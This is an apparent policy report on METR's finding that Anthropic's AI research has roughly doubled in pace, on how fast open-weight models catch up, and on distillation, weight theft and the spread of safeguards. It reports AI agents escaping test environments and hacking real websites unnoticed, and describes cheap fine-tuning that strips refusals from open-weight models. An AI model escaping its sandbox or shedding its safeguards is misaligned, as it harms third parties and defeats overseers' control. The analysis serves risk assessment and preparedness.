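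METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, data on computing and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa notes that METR did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives this judgment and the index results behind it, as Brinsa and Bot Mutiny report them.

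| Basis of the estimate | Pace, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |
| Capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Capability index, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Capability index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

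The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on METR's assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Across their range, Anthropic would be making as much progress in a year as it previously made in anywhere from about 13 months to almost three years.

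Adding the newest unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and no change in the trend. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

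METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Both explanations concern how well the scores reflect ability, so the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is poor evidence that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals.

METR's estimate is also narrower than news coverage such as AP (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's evidence is strongest for clearly specified tasks with results that someone can grade. It is much less clear how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

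### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

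That share matters because Anthropic's test requires double the pace it would expect now without AI's help, as well as double its fastest earlier pace. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra unit, Anthropic would make 1.2 units without it, so its current pace is only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. If the share stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet that requirement. METR's range includes that figure, but its central estimate is lower.

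The baseline METR used to judge the recent pace may also be too low. It covers the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If part of that period was unusually slow, the fastest sustained pace was higher than the baseline and would be harder to double.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded more firmly from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. When she wrote, on November 6, the filing still described the threshold as one Anthropic "may imminently meet". Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She describes the policy's test as whether the pace has doubled from its fastest sustained level before AI contributed much, with automation a plausible cause of the doubling. METR's central estimate roughly meets that test. The case is weaker if the test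 also requires Anthropic to be moving twice as fast as it would today without AI.

Anthropic did not have to settle this, because it based its finding on expected progress. Such a finding is more useful to people outside the company who need time to prepare, since it can come before the models it concerns. It is also harder to check, because outsiders can test a released model but have to take the company's forecasts for its next one largely on trust.

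### What Cotra and Mowshowitz expect next

Cotra thinks a doubling is more significant than it sounds, because it implies that researchers are working far more than twice as fast. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as quickly to double the overall pace, and researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. She uses a simple economic model, Cobb-Douglas, in which labor and computing power matter equally and progress grows with the square root of each. If computing power grows as before, doubling algorithmic progress takes 2² = 4 times as much labor, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much.

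She then raises her estimate because new ideas get harder to find, and a faster laboratory uses up the easy ones sooner. She arrives at a labor speed-up of perhaps 10 times, with wide uncertainty. She pictures this as every researcher at Anthropic having ten days for each day that passes outside.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it is weak support. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the problems it had found in Anthropic's earlier survey would apply at least as much to an emoji vote. Cotra's own figure could also have come out anywhere from 4 to well above 10.

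Cotra writes that if the process compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) within a year. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and that it would probably go very badly. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks. The doubling did not surprise him, but he was surprised that it surprised others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

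Both extrapolations depend on the acceleration continuing, and there is little public evidence on whether it will. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. An emergency planner has good reason to take a one-year scenario seriously, but cannot tell from the published material how likely it is.

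### Low risk from whose models?

The judgments about risk rested on different evidence and covered different dates. A laboratory can speed up a great deal while its current models remain unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But METR's agreement that the risk was low covered only the models Anthropic had on July 15. The estimate of a doubled pace describes October, so METR's agreement does not show that the risk from later models was also low.

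Anthropic had meanwhile become less confident about its own protections. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its broad estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. As an example, Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This is direct evidence about developer readiness, which the speed estimate doesn't provide, and it counts against relying on the company's monitoring to catch problems as they happen.

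Anthropic's definition of absolute risk also left out much about actual conditions in the world. In the biological and chemical weapons section of its February report, Anthropic called its contribution to catastrophic risk very low but not negligible. It said this of both its marginal risk and the absolute risk across the industry, which it defined as the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices similar to its own.

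That definition describes an imaginary industry in which everyone is as careful as Anthropic. It is useful for checking whether Anthropic's standards would be good enough if everyone adopted them. But Northlake, the imaginary company with the hospital-hacking model, could also use it to truthfully report a low absolute risk, because the county hospital might be safe if every developer guarded its models as Northlake does. The calculation would leave out the open-weight model that actually threatens the hospital.

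### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that the stated aim was to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

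The readiness of other developers therefore influenced what Anthropic published, if not the finding itself. A rival that learned how Anthropic had sped up its research might reach the same capabilities sooner, with weaker protections, leaving everyone else less time to prepare. This is a reasonable safety concern, but a company protecting a commercial advantage would say the same thing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges both kinds of reason, explaining that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives evaluators access partly to make up for what it cannot publish.

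Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa recounts that he defended them on both grounds. METR did not endorse the reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

In September, before this dispute, Cotra (2026) described in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* what outsiders lose when evaluators cannot publish their evidence. She argues that competitors learn about each other's safety practices mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. She also argues that independent scientists, who have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do, need the evidence to help set standards, and that everyone needs it to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts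 that some redactions are unavoidable.

Much of the information defenders need is less sensitive than a training method. Northlake could warn the county hospital that it now expects a better hacking model in June instead of December, without revealing anything about how it will build one. Governments and defenders can already learn from METR's headline conclusions that the pace has probably doubled. But as Cotra notes, the redactions also cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. A government would need those reasons, along with the missing analysis of bottlenecks, to judge whether the doubling will last. Sensitive information is also not always easy to separate from the rest. METR found it hard even to describe some redactions without giving away what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

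Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let lawmakers read the report without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals, but software maintainers and hospitals would still have only the public version.

Delays in disclosure add to the harm done by secrecy. The August report described Anthropic's models as of July 15, and METR's view that they might already have crossed the early warning threshold became public 113 days later, on November 5. At double its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in about seven and a half months.

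### Which competitor scenario could now bind Anthropic

The finding also bears on the two commitments about competitors in Anthropic's policy that could require delay. Both depend on a model that crosses the automated R&D threshold, and Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 did. But it had declared the threshold met because of future models, so it is hard to argue that the commitments are still far from applying.

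The commitment to match careful rivals looks less likely to apply than the other one. Anthropic would need strong evidence that every competitor close to the threshold could show that its risks were contained. Only months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since strengthened its controls, but Anthropic would have to be convinced that they were good enough.

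Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Public releases cannot provide that evidence, because rivals may have unreleased models, as Anthropic does with Model 2. Anthropic also has no privileged access to data from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Even METR, after eleven weeks with such access to Anthropic's data, could say only that the pace had probably doubled and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising.

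Anthropic's lesser commitment is to try to copy a rival's better protection. This commitment is the easiest to apply because Anthropic needs to know only what the protection is and roughly what it costs.

The basis Anthropic gave for its November finding concerned its own models and pace, so outsiders cannot tell from it which scenario applies.

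## How do capabilities spread from a leading developer, and how fast?

To know whether it has a clear lead, a developer needs to estimate the capability lag, the time others take to reach a capability after the leader does. Estimates for the best open-weight models range from about two to ten months.

Rivals can match a leading developer's capabilities by doing the research themselves, training on a stronger model's answers, stealing its weights or the methods behind it, reading published papers, or hiring people who already have the expertise. When a rival publishes its own model's weights, the capability also reaches anyone with the hardware to run that model, including people who could not have built it.

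### How to measure a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model's score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

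By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until one does, so it looks shortest on release day. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also close to the best case. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days, so there doesn't seem to be a steady trend in either direction.

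Moonshot trailed Anthropic by less time than the users of its weights did. It unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, twelve days before the weights came out (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so the company was at most 52 days behind Anthropic's public release.

News reports often give the gap in points or percentages. This can make it sound negligible, but the figures don't mean much unless the reader knows how long the leader took to gain those points. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 percent in October. On the index Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, about 8 percent below the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368.

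Measuring the lag in months also has a problem, because the result depends on how fast the leader is moving. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task AI models can complete. Mozilla estimates that this task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. Anthropic gives a faster recent trend for AI models, with task length doubling about every four months. At that pace, the same 1.74-fold difference would be a lag of 3.2 months.

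If Anthropic has doubled its pace, as METR estimated, a rival that stays four months behind now trails by as much progress as Anthropic used to make in eight months.

### Why the estimates disagree

Several groups have used different tests to estimate how far other models lag behind the leading ones. Epoch AI's Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the general Epoch Capabilities Index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Their colleague Barry used a version limited to cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared leading American and Chinese models in five domains. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks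 and separated public tests from private ones.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, November 2026 | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general index, December 2026 | 175 days at release |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
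| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

CAISI's method comes from the design of school exams. It gives each AI model i a capability level θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability level. CAISI finds the levels that best fit the results and compares how the leading American and Chinese models have risen over time.

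On CAISI's scale, every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's (3^2.3). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two estimates differed mostly because they relied on different tests. V4 Pro scored 97% in one high school mathematics competition, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but on PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software into other programming languages, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

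Developers can tune a model for a public test, on purpose or by letting its questions get into the training data, but they cannot easily do that with a private one. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing any results, whereas a developer can publish the ones that make its model look good. So the private results are probably the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

Old tests can also hide a gap between models. Once two models both score close to 100%, the test can't distinguish them, even if one is much better at harder work. SemiAnalysis therefore compares open and closed models in each era using the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

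Even with a single index, a small change in score can change the estimated lag by months. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). Matching Kimi to GPT-5 gives a lag of more than eight months, while matching it to Gemini gives five. The confidence interval for Kimi's score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes both models' scores.

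The lag in one dangerous skill can also differ from the general lag. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general index, but in July it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American cybersecurity evaluation, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack.

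UK AISI's own estimate of the gap depended on the length of the attack. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and a model might stall on long tasks for reasons unrelated to hacking. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The short-task gap is below that range, and the long-task gap is near the low end of it.

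### What unreleased models add

These estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, but its developer had the capability before then. Suppose Northlake, the imaginary company with the hospital-hacking model, finishes training in January and releases the model in April, and an open-weight equivalent appears in September. The lag is five months when measured from the release, but the equivalent actually appeared eight months after Northlake finished training.

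Anthropic's Mythos shows how much the measured lag can depend on the starting date. UK AISI dates Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability to April 2026. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public until June 9, and then with some safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, according to a timeline in Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*. An American developer then found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview could, according to a report by two congressional committee chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). For that skill, the lag was about two months from the public release, about four from April, and longer still from when Anthropic's staff first used the model.

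The correction is less clear for the lag between two companies, because the follower may also have unreleased models. A public lag understates how long the leader had a capability before it reached everyone, but it can either overstate or understate the leader's lead over its nearest rival.

### Catching up independently

A follower has an easier job than the leader because it already knows that the goal is reachable. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with o1-preview that a model could solve harder problems if it was trained to reason at length first, but OpenAI hid the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 reached a comparable level 130 days later. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the method, so everyone else could build on them.

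Followers can also manage with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its much more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Yet the two models, released less than six months apart, scored within two points of each other on Epoch AI's index. Better algorithms and shared methods could explain this, but so could tuning for benchmarks or training on other companies' outputs, and the scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

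Even so, the followers may not close the gap soon. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he adds that closed developers might pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Developers who publish weights for others to run get much less of that feedback. He also thinks the long-term gap depends more on economics than on ability, since a developer has to earn enough to pay for the next model.

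### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers use it all the time to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A rival can do something similar with answers from a public service:

1. The rival collects prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
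3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
4. It trains the student to predict the good answers, one word or piece of a word at a time.
5. It often goes on to train the student by trial and error on similar problems, so that the student can improve beyond what it copied.

In the original distillation technique, the student model learns from the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the words the teacher produced, so a student trained on them learns less from each answer.

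Distillation works very well for step-by-step reasoning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 examples and trained much smaller models on them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error instead.

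Training a student model on a teacher model's answers works badly for broad knowledge and for anything the examples don't cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly picked up its style and hardly improved on tasks that were rare in the training examples. The student's developer also gets none of the teacher's training code, failed experiments or research tools, and the student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer leaves the refusals in at step 3.

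### The 2026 accusations

American complaints about distillation go back at least to DeepSeek's R1. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled leading American models. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained AI-generated text.

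OpenAI renewed its accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House committee, saying DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models. Later that month, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress in April. In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

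In September, a joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Stan (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the advisory also listed which American models each company had targeted.

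The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is much stronger than the evidence about how much it explains. In DeepSeek's own experiment, 800,000 examples greatly improved its small models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about sixteen times that number, so they could plausibly have made a big difference. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of it. They might have helped with a particular skill, but they are unlikely to account for a frontier model, although DeepSeek may have collected much more from other companies.

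Chinese developers had little chance to learn from Mythos before its public release in June, and the public version had safeguards. If Z.ai still matched Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks by August, distilling Mythos can hardly be the whole explanation. But Z.ai could have distilled other models or made quick use of those two months.

The main proponents of the view that distillation is decisive have a stake in the answer. American developers want protection for their products, and members of Congress are arguing for restrictions on China. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* accuses China of theft and sabotage in its title. They may still be right, but an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation would be more convincing than a count of exchanges.

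Blocking distillation would probably lengthen the lag but not stop capabilities from spreading, because a follower would still have its own research, other people's papers and any data it could buy. The congressional chairmen found that American firms were helping to supply data used to train Chinese models.

### Stolen weights and moving people

Stealing a finished model's weights removes the lag at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen. At one byte each, they would take up 3 terabytes, which could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under seven hours. A thief would still need expensive hardware to run the model, but could use it without the developer's account checks and monitoring.

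Model weights can leak without a break-in. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them where anyone could download them. Meta itself publicly released the weights of later Llama models.

Stolen methods are less immediately useful than stolen weights, but they can help with every later model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While involved with two Chinese technology companies, he had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the systems that combine them into supercomputers. The conviction shows that an insider can get such material out, but not how much time the files would have saved anyone.

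Employees can also legally take much of what they know to a new employer. An experienced researcher remembers which ideas failed, so the new employer can avoid months of experiments without receiving any documents. Luo Fuli worked at DeepSeek before Xiaomi hired her to lead the development of its MiMo models, and by October 2026 a MiMo model was among those Kimi K3.1 Pro had to overtake in the rankings. Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to Tencent. Such cases make it plausible that know-how spreads quickly, but nobody can use them to estimate the lag in months, because these companies also hired many other people and bought a lot of hardware.

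Publication is the only channel that a leading developer can mostly close by itself. Anthropic tried to close it by redacting METR's account of how Anthropic had sped up its research. It has less control over what departing employees remember.

### Do safeguards spread as well?

Safeguards spread much less reliably than capabilities do. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. UK AISI notes that these measures depend on controlling access to the model, so a developer loses them for good once it publishes the weights. The remaining safeguards are those built into the model, most commonly training it to refuse harmful requests.

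Determined users can remove an open-weight model's refusals by modifying it. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* describes how Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed nearly all the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model in 2023, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Newer models cost more to modify because they are far larger, but the congressional chairmen put the price for Z.ai's latest model at only a few thousand dollars. UK AISI did not need to modify the open-weight models it tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal.

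Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because it leaves less for an attacker to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. However, they could use the information if it was in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents would get around the filter.

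Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

Moonshot deserves some credit for accepting a worse score to limit misuse. The removal doubled the failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 48 points, when it would have risen by 57.5 without the removal. About five sixths of the new hacking ability remained in a model that anyone can download.

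There are two likely reasons for this. First, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with additional training, so leaving material out of the new stage would not remove knowledge already in the older model. Second, hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skills that Moonshot wanted its model to have, such as reading code, finding bugs and trying again after a failure. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, where more of the danger comes from specialized facts that a general assistant seldom needs.

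Someone could also train the missing material back in. Kimi K3.1 Pro already solves four fifths of the test, so restoring the rest might be fairly easy. The results from *Deep Ignorance* would not necessarily apply to a much larger model that still has most of the skill.

Defenders benefit from open weights too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, also cited in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster, and that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". There is already some evidence of harm. The congressional chairmen cite public reports that whoever breached several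 South Korean banks in the fall of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### Spreading the ability to speed up research

A finished model is a file, and whoever has the file has nearly all of the model's abilities. But a sped-up research program also needs computing power for experiments, a large training system to experiment on, internal tools that let AI agents work inside that system, reliable ways to measure progress, and people who know which results to trust.

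How much a developer gains from a capable model depends heavily on where the model is used, as an example from Anthropic shows. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a few lines of text, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible, work that would normally have taken two to three days. A rival with an equally capable model would get the same benefit only if it had connected the model to its own systems and had tens of thousands of jobs at risk.

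Some research is already cheap enough to do outside the leading developers. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a perfectly trained strong model, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, which a university could afford with a good open-weight model. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Finding out which small-scale results hold at full scale takes computing power that only a few companies have.

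OpenAI has published the most direct comparison with Anthropic. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

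This suggests that OpenAI is on a similar path but doesn't show how far along it is. OpenAI's figures measure success on assigned tasks, whereas METR estimated Anthropic's overall rate of progress, so comparing the two cannot show who is ahead. OpenAI's figures also show that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a laboratory with 500 researchers would use $1.2 million of AI a day, excluding large training runs.

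Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's redactions, which it made because it feared that sharing could speed up its rivals. The two positions are compatible only if developers can share what they learn about the risks without sharing the methods.

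Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models propose programs, test them and build on the best, had made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This shortened the training as a whole by 1%. The figures are more than a year and a half old, so they are a poor guide to the company's current pace, but they illustrate why a large improvement in one part of the work may barely change the total.

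Chinese developers have the same ambition. Luo told an audience of policymakers and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year, and that Xiaomi had begun to see a practical way to achieve it. Luo has a product to promote, and the forecast doesn't show how much faster Xiaomi's research has become.

Rivals' main handicap is probably a lack of computing power. Cotra's model gives a rough idea of how much this matters by treating the pace of progress as the square root of labor times computing power. If Northlake's AI researchers multiply its labor by ten, its progress becomes √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. Suppose a rival then downloads an equally good open-weight model and gets the same tenfold increase in labor, but has only a tenth of Northlake's computing power. Its pace is √(10 × 0.1) = 1, the same as Northlake's before automation.

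Open-weight models may reduce this a little because they are cheap to run. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 for each task it solved reliably, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on the same tasks. That leaves a follower more money for experiments, though it still has to get the chips. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes how China pursues them legally and illegally.

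## Does a leading developer's head start give others time to prepare?

A leading developer's head start helps others prepare only if they hear about the new capability and can act before it spreads. In 2026, for example, Anthropic kept a model with exceptional hacking skills off the market and let selected defenders use it to repair their software. Companies with many engineers fixed many flaws. The volunteers who maintain free software fixed a much smaller share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and few hospitals or utilities had access at first.

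The preparation window is the time between when others learn that a capability exists and when it becomes widely available. It is often shorter than the capability lag, which starts when the leader reaches the capability, even if the leader tells no one.

### Where the idea comes from

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a capability that only one company can afford soon becomes affordable to many. Chips get cheaper and algorithms need less computing power, so the price of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

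Falling costs let smaller developers afford performance that was once the best available, which the paper calls the access effect. They also let the biggest spenders get better performance for the same money, which it calls the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover each dangerous capability before others reach it.

The GPT-3 figures give a rough estimate of how much later other developers catch up to where the leader was. If costs fall tenfold every two years, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget follows after 24 months, and one with half the budget after about seven months (24 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 7.2). Developers that copy the leader can follow sooner. Leaders can also stay further ahead, because they keep raising their budgets and keep their best methods secret.

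Pilz and colleagues describe a "critical period" for building up society's defenses before malicious actors get the capability. In one passage they count it from when the leader discovers the capability, but in their conclusion from when the leader discloses it. The difference matters because a hospital can use only the time after disclosure to prepare.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, consider what people could do with the time. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They divide it into avoidance (making harmful use harder or more costly), defense (making an attempt less likely to succeed) and remedy (limiting the damage afterward).

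Three kinds of protection could help the county hospital threatened by models like the one from Northlake, the imaginary developer. International agreements that make hackers easier to prosecute would be avoidance, replacing the record system would be defense, and paper forms that let staff treat patients during an outage would be remedy. The hospital could print the forms in a week, but replacing the record system would take a year. So the time it needs depends a lot on which protection it is putting in place.

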